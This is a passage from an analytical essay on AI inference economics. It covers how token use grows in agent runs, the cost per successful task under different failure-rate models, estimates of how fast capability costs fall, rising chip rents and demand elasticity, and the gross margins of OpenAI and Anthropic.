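Compaction limits the growth by replacing the older part of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. If the summary is short, the record in the example climbs from about 10,000 to 130,000 tokens, drops back, and climbs again, so an average step reads about 70,000 tokens however long the run lasts. A run of 500 steps would then read about 35 million tokens instead of 255 million. However, the summary loses detail, and Ord guesses that the returns to longer reasoning fall slightly once compaction begins.

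Dividing the work among agents can also save tokens. Five agents taking ten steps each would read 950,000 tokens, about a third of the original 2.95 million, if the task splits cleanly and they don't need to exchange much information. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a task of this kind, a security audit of 512 source files containing about 2.4 million tokens. According to Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, a single agent had used 27.7 million tokens after covering about 7% of the material, 95% of them cached tokens from its own record. A group of agents, each with its own files, finished the audit with 5.6 million. Doubleword puts the costs at about $1,800 for the single agent and $6.70 for the group, but the higher figure is a projection, and the group seems to have used a much cheaper model.

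### Paying for failed attempts

Agents often fail, and a failed attempt uses tokens too. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. When the user can recognize failures at no cost,

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Clark reports results from SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a mostly automated scientific laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of the tasks at $40.61 per attempt, or about $90 per success. Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% at $46.31 per attempt, or about $152 per success. Opus 5 cost 14% more per attempt but, because it failed more often, 69% more per success.

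These figures are averages over different tasks, so $90 would not reliably buy a success on any particular one. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. The easy tasks take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones take 10, so completing every task takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task, rather than the two you would expect from the model's 50% average success rate. If the model lacks a necessary skill, it may fail at a task however many attempts the user pays for.

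Success rates also fall as tasks get longer. The evaluation organization METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took to do them. The length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple explanation for the decline, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive material, and the 50% time horizon H is its half-life:

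success rate = 2^(−t/H)

Here *t* is the length of the task. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its four-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its eight-hour ones. If an attempt costs *a* dollars for each hour the task would take a human, the cost per success is *a*·*t*·2^(*t*/*H*), which eventually grows exponentially with length.

The model fitted METR's data fairly well. It predicts that the time horizon for 80% success is about a third of the one for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this pattern would make sense if long tasks consisted of many necessary steps and agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

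But an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord that the risk of failure is not constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord writes that the risk per minute falls as an agent gets further into a task. The success rate becomes 2^(−(t/H)^k), where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The original half-life model has k = 1. The table below compares the two versions for an agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours, assuming an attempt costs $5 per hour of human work.

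| Task length | Success rate, constant risk | Cost per success, constant risk | Success rate, falling risk | Cost per success, falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | $6 | 74% | $7 |
| 4 hours | 50% | $40 | 50% | $40 |
| 8 hours | 25% | $160 | 35% | $114 |
| 16 hours | 6% | $1,280 | 20% | $393 |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | $204,800 | 6% | $3,159 |

For a week's work, the constant-risk (half-life) model gives a cost 65 times as high as the falling-risk model does. Forecasts that use the half-life model to rule out long tasks as too expensive may therefore be far too pessimistic. On short tasks, the half-life model may instead be too optimistic. It implies that an agent reaches 99% reliability on tasks about 1/70 as long as its 50% time horizon, but in the falling-risk model with k = 0.6, the fraction is closer to 1/1,200. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data about as well and gives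 a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the falling-risk model does. The cost of very high reliability is therefore very uncertain.

Both versions also assume that no work from a failed attempt can be reused. If a user can check the work every hour and repeat only the hour that failed, an eight-hour task costs about $48 instead of $160 with constant risk. With falling risk, it costs about $54 instead of $114, if each new hour starts at the high initial risk. The tests behind METR's data scored every task automatically, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to check.

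### Measured token use

Token use varied widely between products in measurements from 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI reports that Claude Research, an Anthropic product that runs several agents to answer a question, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat. A single agent therefore uses about four times as many tokens as a chat.

For longer work the multiples are much larger. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would take. Agents need thousands of tokens for what a person does in a minute, millions for an hour of human work and billions for a week of it. These figures are best treated as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than AISI's fitted relationship, in which tokens grow with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Even at a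 power of 1, a 40-hour task would need only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, while going from millions to billions is a thousandfold increase.

A power of 1 or less is also lower than the loop formula implies, since without compaction the number of tokens read grows nearly as the square of the number of steps. Compaction could explain the difference, and so could agents taking fewer steps per hour of human work on long tasks.

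According to AISI, the average run on a set of security challenges from the company Irregular cost less than $1 for the easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the hard ones, though a few cost nearly $100. AISI saw no model complete one network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### What each user gets from the same model

One premise of the software analogy is that a company can give every user the complete product at no extra cost. Yahoo saved almost nothing by giving its free users delayed stock prices, but an AI company saves compute on every question when it gives its free users less reasoning.

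A larger token budget can greatly improve results. On short cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated that leading models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. Even if every token cost only the 30 cents per million assumed above for cached input, these budgets would cost 75 cents and $15 per attempt.

METR (2026) proposes rating agents in a way that takes this into account. The user picks the level of spending that maximizes the value of the results minus their cost, and the agent's rating depends on that maximum. In the earlier example, where scores rise from 20% to 80% as the cost per problem goes from 10 cents to $10, a user who values each percentage point at 10 cents does best by spending about $1.30 per problem, which gets a score of 53%. A user who values each point at 50 cents does best by spending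 $6.50, which gets 74%.

On a curve of this shape, the best amount to spend is about 13 times the value of a point, whatever tokens cost. If tokens cost a fifth as much, the first user would still spend $1.30 but would get 74% instead of 53%. Until the curve flattened, cheaper tokens would improve the results without reducing the bill.

For some tasks, performance levels off after relatively few tokens. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on medical questions stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, which cost at most 24 cents at $15 per million. The full-product premise nearly holds for such questions, because a provider can give everyone the model's best answer. It fails for long agent tasks, where a company's advertised results may cost more than most of its users would pay. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects the growth of inference to limit both how many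 people companies can serve and how many can afford the service.

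## How fast inference is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The price of a token, the cost of reaching a given level of performance and the cost of running the best model can move at different rates, and the cost of running the best model has been rising.

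### Three measures of cost

The price per token is what a provider charges, usually quoted per million tokens. Fixed-capability cost is the least a user has to spend to reach a set level of performance, such as 75% on an exam. METR points out that this measure is undefined for a model that cannot reach the score at any price. Frontier spending per task is what it costs to run the best model available at the time on one task.

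The following invented example compares the best model in one year with two models on sale a year later.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 1 | $10 | 10,000 | 50% | $0.10 |
| Small model, year 2 | $1 | 10,000 | 50% | $0.01 |
| Best model, year 2 | $5 | 200,000 | 80% | $1.00 |

Both of the newer models cost less per token. The cost of scoring 50% has fallen tenfold, but a user who always buys the best model now pays ten times as much per task.

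*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in actual prices. The cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The rising trend is less certain, because only five to seven models per benchmark set a new record in the paper's data.

### The cost of a fixed capability

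Epoch AI published an early estimate in March 2025, in Adamczewski (2025), *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, which it summarizes as a yearly price fall of between 9 and 900 times, depending on the level of performance. These figures still circulate, but Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that they are not ideal evidence for the cost of a capability. They track token prices and don't account for reasoning models. If a new model matches an old one's score at half the price per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the user pays five times as much. Epoch AI also thought the older benchmarks were unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data.

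In Epoch AI's revised estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. Its main example came from the mathematics test FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

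Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem with token prices by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

with the score on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c shows how fast the cost changes for models with the same score. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

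The yearly fall in cost was 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, and 11.7-fold on a set of AIME-style mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the 90% confidence interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise. Only the software repair test resembles agent work, so this study provides little evidence about how fast agents are getting cheaper.

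In September 2026, Epoch AI published the more rigorous analysis it had promised. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of achieving a given score had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop.

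The rate depends on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% per quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches it, and 32% per quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

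A single yearly rate can therefore understate early price declines and overstate later ones. At a constant 13-fold a year, a capability becomes 169 times cheaper in two years. If the quarterly price decline instead slows steadily from 66% to 32%, the capability becomes about 350 times cheaper over the same period, and its price then falls much more slowly than the average rate.

### Prices by tier and by model

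Du's study, from March 2026, followed token prices directly. It combined the prices of 318 models on the OpenRouter marketplace with 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026, which Du collected by hand from vendors' pages and industry reports. Du sorted models into tiers by input price and fitted an exponential decline to each:

price = starting price × e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln 2 ÷ λ

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Yearly fall | Variation explained (R²) |
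|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold | 3% |

The fits are weak, and flagship models show practically no trend. A bigger problem is that the tiers are based on price, not measured quality, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves into a lower tier, which hides part of the decline. Du also seems to have applied the tiers inconsistently, since the fitted curve for the middle tier starts at about $61, far above its $5 limit. For models of equal quality, Du found that costs fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year. The slow declines in the table are best read as changes in the price of each class of product, whose quality improves every year.

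Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a much larger dataset of 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu first compared the price of the same product from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found that they fell by about half.

The price of a given model barely falls because companies mostly cut prices by releasing new models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model whose price changed after its release. A customer who never switches models therefore saves almost nothing.

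It is less obvious why Zhu's quality-adjusted rate is so far below 13-fold. One likely reason is that Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including those that are poor value, while Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. Gundlach and colleagues also found declines almost a factor of two smaller when they included models that were worse value than earlier ones. The choice of benchmarks also affects the rate. When Zhu removed benchmarks with signs of contamination, the yearly rate changed by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6, though the ranking of models barely changed.

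Zhu found no clear decline in what buyers paid per completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as token prices fell. But CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) finds that a given level of intelligence cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, based on costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both results can be true if buyers spent the savings on better models and longer reasoning.

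| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Token price at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a fixed capability | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level | about 30-fold |
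| Zhu | Quality-adjusted posted prices | about 2.1-fold |
| Du | Token price within a tier | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

It seems reasonable to estimate that the cost of a capability a leading model has recently reached falls 5- to 13-fold a year. This range applies to buyers who are willing to switch models often and whose work resembles the benchmarks.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues divided the decline into three parts: shrinking profit margins, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. They assumed that prices for open-weight models, which any provider can run, stay close to the cost of the chips, so the decline in those prices reflects technical progress and any faster decline in other models' prices reflects shrinking margins. To split up the technical progress, they used an earlier estimate that hardware costs fall 30% a year for the same performance, and attributed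 the rest to algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and model designs. Their figures give the following factors, which multiply to the total.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| **Total yearly fall** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

The algorithmic part is similar on both tests, which gives it some credibility, although the confidence intervals are wide (1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond). Du also found that almost none of the decline came from hardware, but the method attributes to productivity any decline that hardware does not explain, including any that came from lower margins.

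Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a large one that already produces good reasoning, a technique called distillation. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for each token.

General improvements in training have a similar effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that, because of better algorithms, developers each year need about a sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability. The estimate compares models by putting scores from many benchmarks on one scale, which Epoch AI calls "an early attempt". Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. By that rule, a sixfold saving in training compute would make a model about 2.4 times smaller and cheaper to run, which would account for most of the threefold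 algorithmic decline.

Developers can make inference cheaper by training models to reach an answer in fewer steps. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considerably shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath example, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens.

Better serving software also lets providers run the same model more efficiently. Besides speculative decoding, they can compress the attention cache, move parts of it to cheaper memory, or use sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier text for each new token. The savings are largest for agents and other uses that involve long texts.

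**Chips.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 49% per year since 2023. The gains were uneven, with almost no change until mid-2024 and then a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

This figure may understate the savings on inference, because inference often depends more on memory and the links between chips than on arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes all three. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used this index and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The average chip could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as a year before. In SemiAnalysis' figures, DeepSeek's R1 cost about seven times less to run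 on the GB200 than on the H100, even at the slowest speed, which also suggests a large contribution from hardware. If so, some of what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms may come from chips, at least since Blackwell became common.

### Chip rents are rising

By contrast, the cost of renting chips rose in 2026. Nebius, which rents out computing capacity, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that by late November a B200 cost $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 cost $10.85. The B300's price fell that week, but the prices of the B200, H100 and H200 rose.

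DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Nvidia's November earnings call, reports much larger increases. Customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying twice the original price, and B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. The brief also reports that Asus and Gigabyte raised the prices of graphics cards such as the RTX 5080, which affects people who run models at home. A language model wrote the brief, so its details need some caution, but the other reports also show prices rising.

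According to the same brief, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the cost of AI tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. Chip rents can rise while token costs fall if each chip produces more tokens per hour. If rent rises by 60% and the cost per token falls by 60%, each hour of chip time has to produce four times as many tokens of the same value.

If the cost of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year, a 20% rise in rent delays that fall by less than a month, and a doubling delays it by about three months. Rents matter far more to a provider that keeps running the same model with the same software, because a doubling cancels 1.7 years of average improvement in chip performance per dollar.

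### Whether demand grows faster than prices fall

Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a price change. In the simplest model,

quantity = A × price^(−ε)

where ε is the elasticity and A stands for everything else that affects demand. Total spending is price times quantity, so it changes with price^(1−ε). Suppose the price falls tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.8, spending falls by 37%. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with an elasticity of 1.2 it rises by 58%.

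EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that from October to November 2026, the average price fell 39%, paid token use rose 79%, and spending rose 8%. If the lower price caused all of the extra use, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2, though this is a rough estimate from one month's data.

That assumption is probably wrong. Spending had risen 40% in October, so demand was already growing quickly for other reasons. If use would have grown 20% in November without any price cut, the elasticity falls to about 0.8, which means cheaper tokens left spending lower than it would otherwise have been. The average price is also weighted by volume, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts a price. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

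In theory, the elasticity of demand for tokens should be at least 1 for some work. In the earlier example with test-time compute, the best amount to spend on a problem did not depend on the price of tokens. A user who spends that amount buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. Lower prices also make new tasks worth doing, which pushes the elasticity above 1. On tasks where performance levels off early, such as medical questions, users have no reason to buy more tokens per question, so spending rises only if they ask many more questions.

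Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. CatalystNeuro sees such growth as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The spending figures fit this view but do not prove it, because they include training and because models have also become far more capable. OpenAI's researchers may also pay nothing directly for the agents they use.

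When demand for tokens is elastic, making inference more efficient increases the total demand for chips. Suppose new software halves the compute needed for each token, and the price halves with it. With an elasticity of 1.2, users buy 2.3 times as many tokens, so the total demand for compute rises by 15%. If the supply of chips cannot grow immediately, the cost of renting them rises. This does not happen with ordinary software, because copying it more efficiently does not make anything scarce.

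### Limits of the estimates

All of these studies measure prices, which can fall without any change in cost. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, noting that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at large losses. In an extreme case, a provider might charge twice its cost at first and half its cost two years later, while its price falls 169-fold. Its cost would then have fallen 42-fold, or 6.5-fold a year instead of 13-fold. Subsidies could account for a large part of the measured decline over a short period, but not for most of it over many years, because the gap between price and cost cannot keep widening.

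Margins can also shrink suddenly when a competitor arrives. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek offered R1 for $0.55 a few months later. Du concludes that the higher price of reasoning models reflects market power, which may be too strong because R1 could have been cheaper to run. But Roodman and Bye also suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start.

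Benchmarks probably make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general use. A small model that matches a large one on science questions may fail more often at unfamiliar work, and each failure adds to the cost of a completed task. Roodman's five benchmarks contain no long office or software tasks, so the 13-fold rate may not apply to such work.

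Epoch AI also thinks there is probably a minimum number of parameters below which a model cannot have strong general abilities as an agent, however its developer trains it. Nobody has established what that minimum is. Once models reached it, developers could no longer save money by making them smaller, although they could still shorten the reasoning and improve the serving software. If better chips were the only remaining source of savings, at 49% a year, a tenfold fall in cost would take nearly six years, compared with eleven months at Roodman's current rate.

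## Gross margins at the companies that build the models

Company accounts give some idea of what providers spend on inference and what they charge for it. This helps show whether selling inference can be as profitable as selling software. Even with a positive marginal cost, inference can earn a high gross margin if the price is high enough.

Suppose a developer of AI models sells a coding task that costs $3 in inference.

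| Price of the task | Inference cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3.00 | 85% |
| $10 | $3.00 | 70% |
| $5 | $3.00 | 40% |
| $5 | $0.75 | 85% |

At a price of $20 and an inference cost of $3, the developer's gross margin is 85%, which is higher than a typical software company's. If a rival forces the price down to $5 and the cost stays the same, the margin falls to 40%. It returns to 85% if the inference cost also drops by three quarters, to $0.75. A developer's margin therefore depends on whether its costs fall as fast as its prices.

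### OpenAI while GPT-5 was its main model

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated what OpenAI earned between August 7 and December 11, 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. They relied mainly on press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff. Data on costs and revenue exist only for the whole company, so the estimate covers everything OpenAI sold in that period, including ChatGPT subscriptions and access to older models.

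| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

These figures give a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. After the other costs in the table, but before research spending, OpenAI roughly broke even. It also had to pay Microsoft, a major investor and compute supplier, a share of its revenue, about 20% according to press reports.

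Sevilla and colleagues derived the 30% from a reported margin of 33% for 2025, so it is not independent evidence about OpenAI's margin. The reported margin implied that inference cost $8.8 billion that year. They assigned part of this to the GPT-5 period in proportion to revenue, then added $200 million for other computing costs.

OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5 while it was the leading model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and made $2 billion of gross profit on $6 billion of revenue in the four months after it. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the money, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three. With an 85% gross margin, the same revenue would have just covered the $5 billion.

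The choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary. It leaves out the research behind earlier reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which GPT-5 built on, and includes work that also helped GPT-5's successors. Still, the comparison points to a real difference from ordinary software. A software company also pays for development out of its gross profit, but it can often sell a finished program for years. Sevilla and colleagues compare a leading AI model to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

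### OpenAI's audited accounts and its free users

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering its product, was about $7.5 billion. That gives a gross margin of about 43%, higher than the 33% in earlier press reports.

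The gap is most likely due to the inference that OpenAI provides to free users. A 33% margin implies $8.8 billion in inference costs, more than the entire cost of revenue in the accounts. If that figure is right, OpenAI must record some of its inference costs elsewhere.

Sevilla and colleagues think the cost of inference for free users appears under sales and marketing, because OpenAI reportedly spent $300 million on that category in 2024 but $2 billion in the first half of 2025 alone. Advertising is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Inference for free users would explain it, and could count as marketing because the free version of ChatGPT is OpenAI's main way of attracting customers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users. That leaves around $4 billion for free users.

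The audited figure also seems to include Microsoft's share of revenue, which the 33% leaves out. That share is reportedly 20%, or $2.6 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion for paying users' inference gives $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion in the accounts, and customer support and payment fees could make up the difference. This is a reconstruction from press reports, but it fits Cape Fear Advisors' statement that about 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

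OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 can therefore be almost anything between 13% and 66%, depending on which costs it includes:

| Costs included | Amount | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| All inference | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| All inference and Microsoft's share of revenue | $11.4 billion | 13% |

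The 66% margin is the most relevant figure for the cost of serving one more paying customer, though it is an average and so only a rough guide. An estimate of the cost of one more user of any kind has to include free users. Sevilla and colleagues leave out Microsoft's share because it mostly determines how the two companies divide the profits and has little to do with what AI costs to run.

OpenAI differs most from a software company in how much it spends on serving free users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by the end of 2025, so the $4 billion spent on free users comes to only about $5 a year each, but the total is about a third of OpenAI's revenue. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that ads in ChatGPT could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users, or between half and nearly four times what the free users cost.

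OpenAI's gross margin fell between 2024 and 2025, moving further from the higher margins typical of software. In 2024, according to figures that Sevilla and colleagues cite, OpenAI had revenue of $4 billion and spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting, a margin of 40%. In 2025 the comparable margin was 33%. Inference became much cheaper for a given level of capability, but OpenAI's spending on it grew slightly faster than its revenue.

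### Revenue per dollar of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day of trading on the Nasdaq exchange at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

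The prospectus reports what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives a ratio of about 0.40 for early 2025, which means Anthropic spent about $2.50 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. The later figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The compute figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the others.

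| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

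Each additional dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of additional compute costs between the first and second quarters of 2026, and 80 cents between the second and third.

The main reason, which Anthropic gives in its amended filing, is that it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had a smaller effect. They reduced revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and without them the ratio would have been 1.78 instead of 1.72.

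If the higher price of short-term compute explains all of the remaining fall, Anthropic paid about 40% more for that compute than it would have under its long contracts. That is plausible, since the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. But Anthropic may also have done more training, which lowers the ratio without making any customer's task more expensive.

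A ratio of 1.72 means that 42% of revenue remained after all compute costs, including some for models that customers had not yet seen. Because the ratio includes training and research, it measures neither gross margin nor marginal cost.

### What the 85% margin measures

According to the prospectus, Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its gross margin in the usual sense was therefore about 85%. The figure in the headline of Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, is probably also a gross margin in this sense.

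Despite an 85% gross margin, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months. Its gross profit of about $13.9 billion was less than what it spent on research, pay and other operating costs.

The margin rose quickly. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, which implies a gross margin of about 12%. Over the year, revenue grew 14-fold and the cost of revenue only 2.4-fold, so revenue per dollar of cost rose about sixfold.

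Several things could have contributed to this. The cost of providing a given level of capability falls perhaps 5- to 13-fold a year, so a company that holds its prices steady will see its margin rise sharply. Anthropic also gained many more customers, which keeps chips busier and allows larger batches, and its newer models do work that customers will pay more for. The accounts don't show how much each of these contributed.

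An 85% margin is plausible at current prices. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for its Opus 5.5 model, according to Sacra, so an 85% margin on those tokens would require producing them for $3 or less per million. LMSYS's 96-chip system produced output from DeepSeek's model for the equivalent of $0.39 per million, so Opus 5.5 could cost seven times as much to run and still earn that margin. Discounts and input tokens complicate the comparison, but DeepSeek's model, which is open-weight and has hundreds of billions of parameters, is a reasonable guide to the rough cost.

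How Anthropic divides its compute between serving and research matters more. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and its cost of revenue was 27% of that. Some of the other 73% could be inference that a stricter definition of cost of revenue would include, such as answers to free users, if Anthropic accounts for them the way OpenAI appears to. The table shows how the margin would change if part of the remaining $6.5 billion counted as the cost of serving customers.

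| Share of other compute counted as serving cost | Total serving cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| A quarter | $4.0 billion | 75% |
| Half | $5.7 billion | 65% |
| All | $8.9 billion | 45% |

The last row is an extreme case, because Anthropic trained several models in that period. Leaving aside smaller delivery costs such as customer support, Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was therefore at least about 45%, no matter how it divided its compute. That is well above the 33% that OpenAI earned in 2025, counting all its inference costs.

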